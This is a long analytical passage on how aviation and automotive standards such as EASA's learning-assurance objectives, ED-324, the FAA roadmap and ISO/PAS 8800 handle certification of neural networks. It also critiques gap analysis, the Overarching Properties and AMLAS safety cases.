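In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level. Its objectives call for evidence about the finished model rather than restoring that step. Under LM-02 and LM-05, applicants choose performance measures and check the model against them on independent data. LM-04 calls for quantified bounds on generalisation, the inequality that Balduzzi and colleagues set out for the landing system.

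Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to support such bounds with both extensive tests and theoretical analysis. EASA also managed MLEAP, a two-year research project that it says aimed to find concrete means of compliance for learning assurance.

The amount of data depends on the error rate the applicant has to show. To show an error rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, an applicant needs a test of 299 independent images with no errors. For an error rate below 1 in 100,000, the number is about 300,000. Images from the same landing would not count as independent, so collecting 300,000 could require a very large number of flights.

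The ED-324 draft also relies on measured performance. In their presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE equate safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some errors. They also describe a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". The two statements are compatible only if "correct" means the model meets its threshold. A runway detector with a required accuracy of 99 per cent would then be correct even if it gave a wrong answer for one image in 100.

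The new objectives give applicants a test they can pass or fail, which improves on a tracing objective that nobody can meet. However, they close the gap only if the system's safety assessment accounts for the remaining errors. Conventional safety assessments assign no failure rate to software, so engineers have no established place to enter a 1 per cent error rate. Somebody also still has to decide what the aircraft does when the model gets an image wrong.

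ISO/PAS 8800 has a subsection on restricting "AI output insufficiencies" and another on measures and thresholds. These resemble Salay and Czarnecki's proposal to derive an acceptable error rate from the safety requirements. The document also requires an assurance argument for each project, so developers have to explain why their threshold is safe enough.

### Unintended behaviour

Under the ED-324 approach, DO-178C's structural coverage objectives still apply to the inference code. At level C, the highest level the draft covers, they require statement coverage, meaning that the tests must execute every line. Evidence about what the network has learned must come from the new verification work.

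Under EASA's approach, several kinds of evidence serve that purpose. Applicants test how the model responds to noise, small changes and abnormal situations. They also provide explanations that help engineers and certifiers understand its behaviour, such as heatmaps showing which parts of an image influenced an output. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk where full insight into the model may not be achievable. An applicant may then rely on a monitor instead of finding out what the network has learned. Similarly, Dmitriev and colleagues used a second network and a monitor to justify missing evidence at level C.

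The measures in ISO's draft annex include checks on the features a model uses and maps of the image areas that affect its output, much like the blurring test on Daedalean's runway extractor.

The FAA has taken a different approach, asking for evidence about six characteristics of the deployed model:

- precision, or how closely its outputs agree with the expected ones in the data;
- behaviour, both intended and unintended;
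- expected error in use;
- the level of confidence in its outputs;
- sensitivity to changes in the input;
- completeness of the data over the range of valid inputs.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA defines intended behaviour as the model's output for inputs inside its operational design domain, and unintended behaviour as its output for inputs outside that domain. Under this definition, a detector that mistakes a row of hangars for a runway in ordinary daylight shows intended behaviour with a large error. DO-178C does not limit unintended functions to inputs outside the domain.

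The FAA's definition is easier to apply because an applicant can check whether an input is inside the domain. But it reclassifies the hangar problem from "unintended behaviour" to "precision", where tests will find it only if the data contains suitable images. The new objectives come closer to merely renaming this gap than any of the other three. They add useful searches for unexpected behaviour, but engineers can't tell from those searches when they have looked hard enough.

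### From the trained model to the onboard one

EASA's LM-06 requires applicants to document every change they make when moving a model from the training computer to the onboard one, and to show that these changes do not degrade its behaviour. LM-03 requires them to identify the training hardware and software, and to qualify these tools if they want certification credit for them. EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the fixed model that will fly. If the onboard platform later changes, the applicant must analyse which objectives to demonstrate again.

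The ED-324 draft places its check on the integrated model at the same point. One section of ISO's draft annex covers the target computer, including changes to parameters and training a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger one.

These objectives largely close the gap because engineers can run the original and onboard models on the same images and examine every difference. They still need to decide which differences matter. Suppose each model is wrong on 100 of 10,000 images, but only 70 of those images are the same. Both models are 99 per cent accurate, yet the onboard model makes 30 new errors. If all 30 come from one airport, the conversion has made the system worse there. An applicant should therefore compare individual answers as well as the overall score.

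### Status in late 2026

ED-324 was still unfinished in October 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from 1 August to mid-September 2025. An earlier SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication that June. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), issued in June, still listed ED-324 as under development. By October, EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, gave a new target of 31 December 2026.

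The delay affects EASA, which is writing rules under a task called RMT.0742. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was concerned that the standard might not be ready in time to support the rules. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Bailey's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as its planned date.

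Until the rules are final, EASA handles applications through special conditions and similar case-by-case documents based on its concept paper. This approach is partly like the FAA's, although the two regulators describe their strategies differently.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out seven principles but no detailed certification rules. The FAA wants applicants to use existing aviation processes unless these are clearly inadequate, begin with low-risk uses, and treat a system's designers as accountable for it. It also wants to build on industry standards.

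One project has already produced an agreed method of compliance. Collins Aerospace developed a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing power. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. Collins and the FAA then recorded in an approved "issue paper", a document for settling novel certification questions, how this evidence could satisfy the rules.

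This supports Dmitriev and colleagues' view that a frozen network can be acceptable at level D, but the case was a favourable one. The conventional algorithm could supply the right answers for testing, so Collins did not have to specify what a runway or a pedestrian looks like. The agreement also does not establish a general method. Werner and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems, and *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) describes uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

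For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, which requires less consensus than a full International Standard. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for cases where the system performs inadequately without malfunctioning, such as when a pedestrian detector works as built but misses someone in fog.

ISO is developing a new edition of ISO 26262, but the 2018 edition remains current. The gap analysis in ISO/PAS 8800 refers to Parts 4 and 6 of the 2018 edition, so ISO will have to revise the analysis if it changes the requirements in those parts. The 2018 edition similarly made parts of Salay and Czarnecki's analysis out of date.

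### What the new documents leave out

The first issue of ED-324 covers only software levels C and D and the equivalent levels for air traffic systems. The committee has not agreed on guidance for A or B. Developers must still begin with a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the resulting level is above C. The draft could cover two of the three versions of the airport sign classifier, the one that reads signs aloud and the one that can brake, but not the one that guides an autonomous aircraft.

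EASA also initially excludes networks in level A or B items. This cut-off depends more on the consequences of failure than on the number of difficult objectives, because most of the problems with tracing and reviewing a design already arise at level C, where the new documents have to address them.

EASA also refuses to lower the assurance required of a network just because it is part of a larger system. This could make it harder to build a level C system from two level D networks, as Dmitriev and colleagues proposed, although their argument is based on the whole architecture.

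ED-324's first issue covers only frozen models trained on labelled examples, so it does not address the difficulties Wilkinson and colleagues described with adaptive flight controllers. The draft also leaves human factors and information security to separate reports, which EUROCAE aimed to complete by the end of 2026. The security group planned its own gap analysis.

EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper in June, extending its guidance to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or knowledge. Comments closed on 12 August. Because the issue is still a proposal, it does not yet give applicants a settled way to comply.

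ISO/PAS 8800 has a wider scope, since it is not restricted to particular vehicle functions or AI methods, but it provides less detail. ISO states in the introduction that the range of uses and the speed of change make detailed requirements impossible. ISO also says that the document does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, which most of the camera systems in the gap analyses use. A developer who follows the document's life cycle must still decide how much testing a pedestrian detector needs. A section on retraining and reapproving models after release offers a route for updates made outside the vehicle.

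### A gap analysis of ED-324

The committee already plans to examine its own standard for gaps. EUROCAE lists a draft report, *Reinforcement Learning Considerations and Gap Analysis for ED-324/ARP6983*, with a target date of 30 June 2027. The committee intends to cover reinforcement learning in the second issue of the standard.

Reinforcement learning, which uses rewards and penalties instead of labelled examples, often takes place in a simulator. Developers can freeze the resulting model before deployment, so this is a separate question from learning in operation. Suppose a network learns to steer an aircraft along taxiways and receives a penalty whenever it leaves the centre line. A preliminary analysis might reach these verdicts:

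| Item | Possible verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | Met as written | Developers can label the weights, simulator and reward rules |
| Correct labels on training data | Not applicable | The training has no labelled answers |
| Independent test data | Met after adaptation | Testers can use airports that were absent from training |
| Match between trained and onboard models | Met as written | Engineers can compare the two frozen versions |
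| Representative training data | Met after adaptation, if at all | The network's own actions affect which situations it encounters |

The last item is the most difficult. A network that quickly learns to stay near the centre line will rarely practise recovering from the edge of the taxiway, even if the simulator can represent that situation. Checking the simulator alone would not reveal this, so developers would also have to record where the network went during training.

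The committee will first have to decide whether the simulator, the reward rules, the recorded experience, or all of them correspond to the training data. Analysts of DO-178C faced the same kind of choice about the weights. The committee also has to do this analysis while ED-324 is still changing, so a revised objective could require a new verdict.

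## Objections to clause-by-clause analysis

A finding that a network can meet a standard is useful only if meeting the standard makes the network safe. A gap analysis supports that conclusion only if three premises hold:

- Software that complies with the standard is safe enough.
- Each item in the standard contributes to this safety in a way that an analyst can identify.
- If developers meet each item or replace it with something that does the same job, the software stays as safe as before.

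All three are open to question, even for conventional software.

### Whether the standards make software safe

In *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* (2012), Holloway called the evidence for DO-178B's success quite strong. He wrote that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error, and that software had also prevented accidents. For example, ground proximity warning systems, which rely heavily on software, had nearly eliminated cases of crews flying a working aircraft into the ground.

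Graydon and Holloway, who organised a 2014 workshop on how to assess software safety standards, write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that there is little compelling evidence that the standards are effective overall. A good safety record could have another cause, such as developers who are careful whether or not a standard requires it. Standards also change between editions, and some assessors are reportedly more lenient than others. A standard that suited past systems may work less well for more autonomous ones.

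Serious accidents are also too rare to measure easily. Designers of large aircraft usually aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate at 95 per cent confidence from experience, they would need about three billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to log that many hours.

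The record also depends on what counts as a software error. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight control software worked largely as its designers had specified, but it repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. DO-178C takes system requirements as given, so software can comply with it and still do something dangerous. Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that faulty requirements are a bigger problem than faulty implementation.

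There is also no agreed definition of an effective standard. The workshop produced several candidates. A standard might reduce uncertainty about whether software is safe, or prevent particular known mistakes. It might also work less directly, by teaching good practice, keeping out incompetent developers, or giving certifiers the power to insist on changes. Several participants thought the best teams would build acceptably safe software without any standard.

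What a gap analysis should look for depends on how DO-178C works. If the standard works by filtering out faults, replacement objectives must filter out the faults of trained networks. If it works mainly because certifiers can refuse approval, their ability to judge when to refuse a neural network may matter more.

A verdict of "met as written" shows only that a neural network has the same kind of evidence as ordinary software, and nobody has measured how much that evidence is worth. These objections do not show that the standards fail.

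### Working out what an objective is for

Holloway and Graydon wrote out the argument implicit in DO-178C as an assurance case, which is like a safety case but can cover properties besides safety. They used the standard's own words where possible, speculated as little as they could, and finished writing the argument before judging it.

At Level D, the conclusion that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety follows from two claims, that the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements and that the object code properly refines the high-level requirements. Both claims are about correctness, so they support a conclusion about safety only if a separate safety process has already put everything necessary for safety into the system requirements and chosen the right software level. Holloway and Graydon question whether the two processes can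 stay separate as software takes on more functions. Trained networks add to this doubt, because developers may not discover which conditions cause errors until after training.

The argument also needs reasons why the evidence is sufficient, and these are mostly missing. At Level D, developers show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements and are accurate, consistent and traceable. Neither DO-178C nor its companion volume explains why this is enough at Level D, or why Level C also requires the high-level requirements to be verifiable. Holloway and Graydon could write only that the listed evidence is sufficient. Committee members had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but not on why, and they agreed even less on why objectives were assigned to particular levels.

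An analyst who judges an objective by its intent often has to guess the intent. Even when a reason is stated, as it is for structural coverage, there may be more than one. Holloway lists three purposes for structural coverage: checking how thorough the requirements-based tests were, showing that developers verified the code's structure to the degree its software level requires, and helping to show that the software has no unintended functions. An analyst who considers only the thoroughness of testing might accept a measure of how many weather and light conditions the test images cover, but one who considers unintended functions would not.

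The required amount of coverage is no easier to translate to neural networks. The companion volume says only that statement coverage was "deemed satisfactory" for Level C. It describes MC/DC as a compromise based on three aircraft programmes that had adapted a method for testing hardware logic. Neither explanation helps an analyst choose an equivalent threshold.

This affects some gap analyses more than others. Wilkinson and colleagues took most of their statements of intent from the companion volume, so readers can check them. Salay and colleagues had to supply their own when they suggested describing ISO 26262 methods by intent.

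The reconstruction is also relevant to the disagreement about low-level requirements. Holloway and Graydon place these requirements in a supporting argument about confidence, not in the main argument that the software is correct. On this reading, a network without readable low-level requirements could still satisfy its high-level requirements, but there would be less reason to believe that it does. That favours Dmitriev and colleagues' attempt to compensate with other evidence at Level C. However, people who heard presentations of Holloway and Graydon's work often asked about this placement, and the two acknowledge that other versions of the argument are possible.

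Holloway (2015), in *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, points out that as long as the reasoning remains implicit, it is hard to know which evidence matters most, or what developers can change or drop without harm. Anyone proposing a replacement for an objective needs to know both.

### Replacements that work separately but not together

Even if an analyst correctly identifies the purpose of every clause, the replacements may not work as well together as the original requirements. Suppose a conventional landing program contains 100 faults. Code review alone would find 80, and so would testing alone. If the two checks miss faults independently, testing would find 16 of the 20 that review missed, leaving four.

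For a network, developers replace code review with an inspection of the image labels, and replace the program's tests with independent test images. Suppose experiments show that each replacement finds 80 faults out of 100, as the original check did. An analyst who compares the items one at a time would call both replacements adequate. If the two checks missed faults independently, about four faults would remain after both. But if the people who inspect the labels and the people who label the test images follow the same written guide, both checks could miss the same 20 faults, all caused by mistakes in the guide.

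One such mistake could involve a displaced threshold, a line partway along a runway that marks where the landing area begins. If the guide tells staff to mark the start of the paved surface instead, the network will learn to guide aircraft to land too early. The training labels and the expected test answers will both match the guide. A programmer could misread the requirement in the same way, and a reviewer might not notice. But a tester who worked independently, using the high-level requirement, could expect a different answer and find the fault.

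Graydon and Holloway make the general point that a technique's value may depend on which other techniques developers use with it. At Levels A and B, DO-178C requires someone other than the developer to carry out many of the checks. An analyst can judge every item carefully and still overlook whether the replacements preserve this independence, because that depends on the whole set.

Luettig and colleagues built a system that mistook a green LED for a blue one. That LED had also passed several reasonable checks. The researchers found the error in measurements they had taken to test whether temperature affected the system.

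Some of the studies partly avoid this objection. Dmitriev and colleagues kept the development of their two sign classifiers largely separate, and Balduzzi and colleagues include an independent review of the data and learning records. The objection applies more strongly to the method counts for ISO 26262, because each method is counted as usable or unusable regardless of what else the team does.

### Weaknesses in how analysts reach their verdicts

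A list of existing objectives can also leave out hazards its writers never considered. For example, someone could put stickers on an airport sign so that a classifier misreads it. Graydon and Holloway note that safety standards traditionally exclude deliberate attacks, although these can make a system unsafe. An analyst who works only through such a standard will have nowhere to record the problem.

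This objection applies most clearly to Dmitriev and colleagues' study of the sign classifier, which had no formal safety assessment. It applies less to Salay and colleagues, who added the danger that drivers stop paying attention, or to Wilkinson and colleagues, who set safety objectives for the whole system. Delseny and colleagues avoided it by starting from properties instead of clauses. Luettig and colleagues included a safety assessment and found that treating another device as an LED could cause a fire, which they classed as catastrophic. They could not have found this by asking whether each software objective applied.

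Another objection is that counts give equal weight to items of unequal importance. If a Level D system's only failure were that its object code did not comply with its high-level requirements, it would still meet 25 of 26 objectives, or 96 per cent. It would get the same score if it failed only an administrative objective. Salay and Czarnecki's impact score only partly corrects this, because its weights come from ISO 26262's own recommendations. The objection does not affect Dmitriev and colleagues' result at Level D, because weights make no difference if an applicant meets every applicable objective. It also does not apply to Redman and colleagues or the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee, who did not base their conclusions on totals.

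Few people made the judgments, and none of the main studies measured how well independent analysts agreed. Jacklin worked alone, and Salay and two colleagues sorted the ISO 26262 methods themselves. Suppose two analysts sorted the 34 unit-level methods separately and agreed on 17. If each put 40 per cent in one category and 30 per cent in each of the other two, they would agree on 34 per cent by chance (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, would be:

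(0.50 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.24

A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance, so verdicts with this score would depend heavily on who did the sorting. Such a test would take little effort. Henriksson and colleagues' interviews are only a partial substitute, because their two experts had already seen the Waterloo comments. The industry committees had many more members, but they reached consensus through discussion, so their agreement was not independent.

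Holloway and Graydon also report no measure of agreement for their reconstruction, though they asked FAA staff and conference audiences to comment on it and two people reviewed it in full.

Some authors also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Balduzzi and colleagues all worked for Daedalean, which planned to certify the landing system they were studying. Honeywell and many members of the industry groups also make aircraft systems. This is a reason to examine favourable conclusions closely, though not to dismiss the evidence. Balduzzi and colleagues published their network's large errors on new runways and its failed approaches, even though these results did not help their product. University researchers had no comparable product to sell, but those who propose new verification methods may benefit from finding gaps that their methods could fill.

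### The Overarching Properties

One alternative is to drop the list of objectives and ask an applicant to argue directly that the system is acceptable. An FAA-sponsored group developed the Overarching Properties, which provide three claims for such an argument. In brief, Intent means that the written description of the system covers what stakeholders need, including whatever the safety assessment and regulations require. Correctness means that the system matches that description under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond the description has no unacceptable effect on safety.

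Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, say that checklists work well for mature technologies, where people agree on both the objectives and how to meet them. For a new technology, the applicant would also have to propose the objectives and justify them. An applicant who replaced code coverage with data coverage for the runway detector would have to explain why data coverage, together with the other evidence, made the detector acceptable. A regulator could object that no check would reveal the detector's reliance on hangars.

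This approach would address several of the objections, because the applicant must state the reasoning and consider the evidence as a whole. When Luettig and colleagues assessed the LED classifier, they found that many objectives in EASA's guidance did not apply. The Overarching Properties helped them identify several defeaters (reasons to doubt an argument). According to Daw and Holloway, these included the difficulty of defining the operating conditions and of showing that the tests covered them, which other approaches had left implicit. The comparison is useful but not independent, since one team did both analyses and Daw co-wrote both papers.

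The approach also assumes that stakeholders know enough to express the behaviour they want, an assumption hard to meet for many networks. An applicant would therefore have as much trouble showing Intent for a pedestrian detector as meeting the requirements clause in ISO 26262.

Another example is a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft power supply. Daw and Holloway report that its assessors established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because the data was not representative enough. The assessment therefore identified a gap without closing it. Establishing Innocuity alone would not show that the monitor is safe, because reporting a failing battery as healthy would be a failure of Correctness.

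Assessors have no fixed standard for deciding when an argument is good enough. The working group spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria, but case studies showed flaws in that approach, and the group published the properties without criteria. Patmos' *Overarching Properties*, a page from an engineering consultancy, reports concerns at a 2016 FAA workshop about training, consistency, oversight, cost savings and acceptance by other authorities. Without agreed criteria, two assessors could easily reach different decisions, so the problem of unmeasured agreement would remain.

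Holloway's *Understanding the Overarching Properties* describes the properties in detail, but it is not official guidance and does not necessarily represent the group's unanimous view. The approach also does not remove commercial interests. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) explains how to build and judge the arguments. Wasson's employer, the aircraft developer Joby Aviation, partly funded her contribution.

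### Safety cases and AMLAS

Safety cases also make the reasoning explicit. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, guides developers in building a safety case for a trained component. It has six stages: defining the scope of the assurance, setting safety requirements for the component, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has activities and a template for its part of the argument.

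A car with a pedestrian detector might have a safety requirement to stop before reaching anyone on a crossing. Developers would turn this into requirements for the detector, such as how far away it must find a person and how often it may fail. They would then argue that the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements. A shortage of wheelchair users in the training images would weaken that argument even if no clause in an older standard mentioned it.

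Like DO-178C, AMLAS starts with safety requirements from a separate process that covers the whole system. If those requirements omit a hazard, developers can build a sound argument for an unsafe detector. AMLAS does not specify how much data is enough, so developers must justify their own threshold and an assessor must judge the justification. Teams may also fill in the templates mechanically, turning the argument into another checklist.

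Little empirical evidence exists about the benefits of safety cases. At the 2014 workshop, Holloway and Johnson proposed investigating whether assessors have the skills and education to judge them. Safety cases therefore also face the objection that nobody has measured how well standards work. Their main advantage is that a critic can see which step of the reasoning to challenge.

### What gap analysis still offers

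The lack of evidence about existing standards can also be a reason to keep them. Graydon and Holloway warn that seemingly harmless changes could disrupt whatever has been keeping software safe. If nobody knows which objectives matter most, a regulator has good reason to retain those that still apply and demand an explanation for each departure. A gap analysis lists those departures.

Continuity with DO-178C also has practical value. An aircraft with one neural network will still contain much conventional software, and its developers and certifiers already know the standard. The inference code and the version records for the weights do not need a new approach to assurance. A team writing a safety case from scratch could forget version control, which the standard covers in its configuration management objectives.

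Gap analysis is also a good way to find assumptions that no longer hold. Wilkinson and colleagues found that requirements-based testing relies on the software not changing after it is tested. Spanfelner and colleagues found that each step of the V-model depends on engineers knowing enough about the world to refine the previous step. An applicant who started with a general claim that the system was safe could leave either assumption unstated.

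A gap analysis provides stronger evidence when it finds a gap than when it finds none. Graydon and Holloway describe assessing a standard by testing conditions that must hold for it to work. This can reveal a problem but cannot prove that the standard works, because an unknown condition may still fail. Similarly, if a gap analysis finds that nobody can trace a network's weights to its requirements, it has identified a specific piece of missing evidence, even if the analyst overlooked other problems. But a finding that the network meets every item in the analysis supports a claim of safety only if those items are sufficient.
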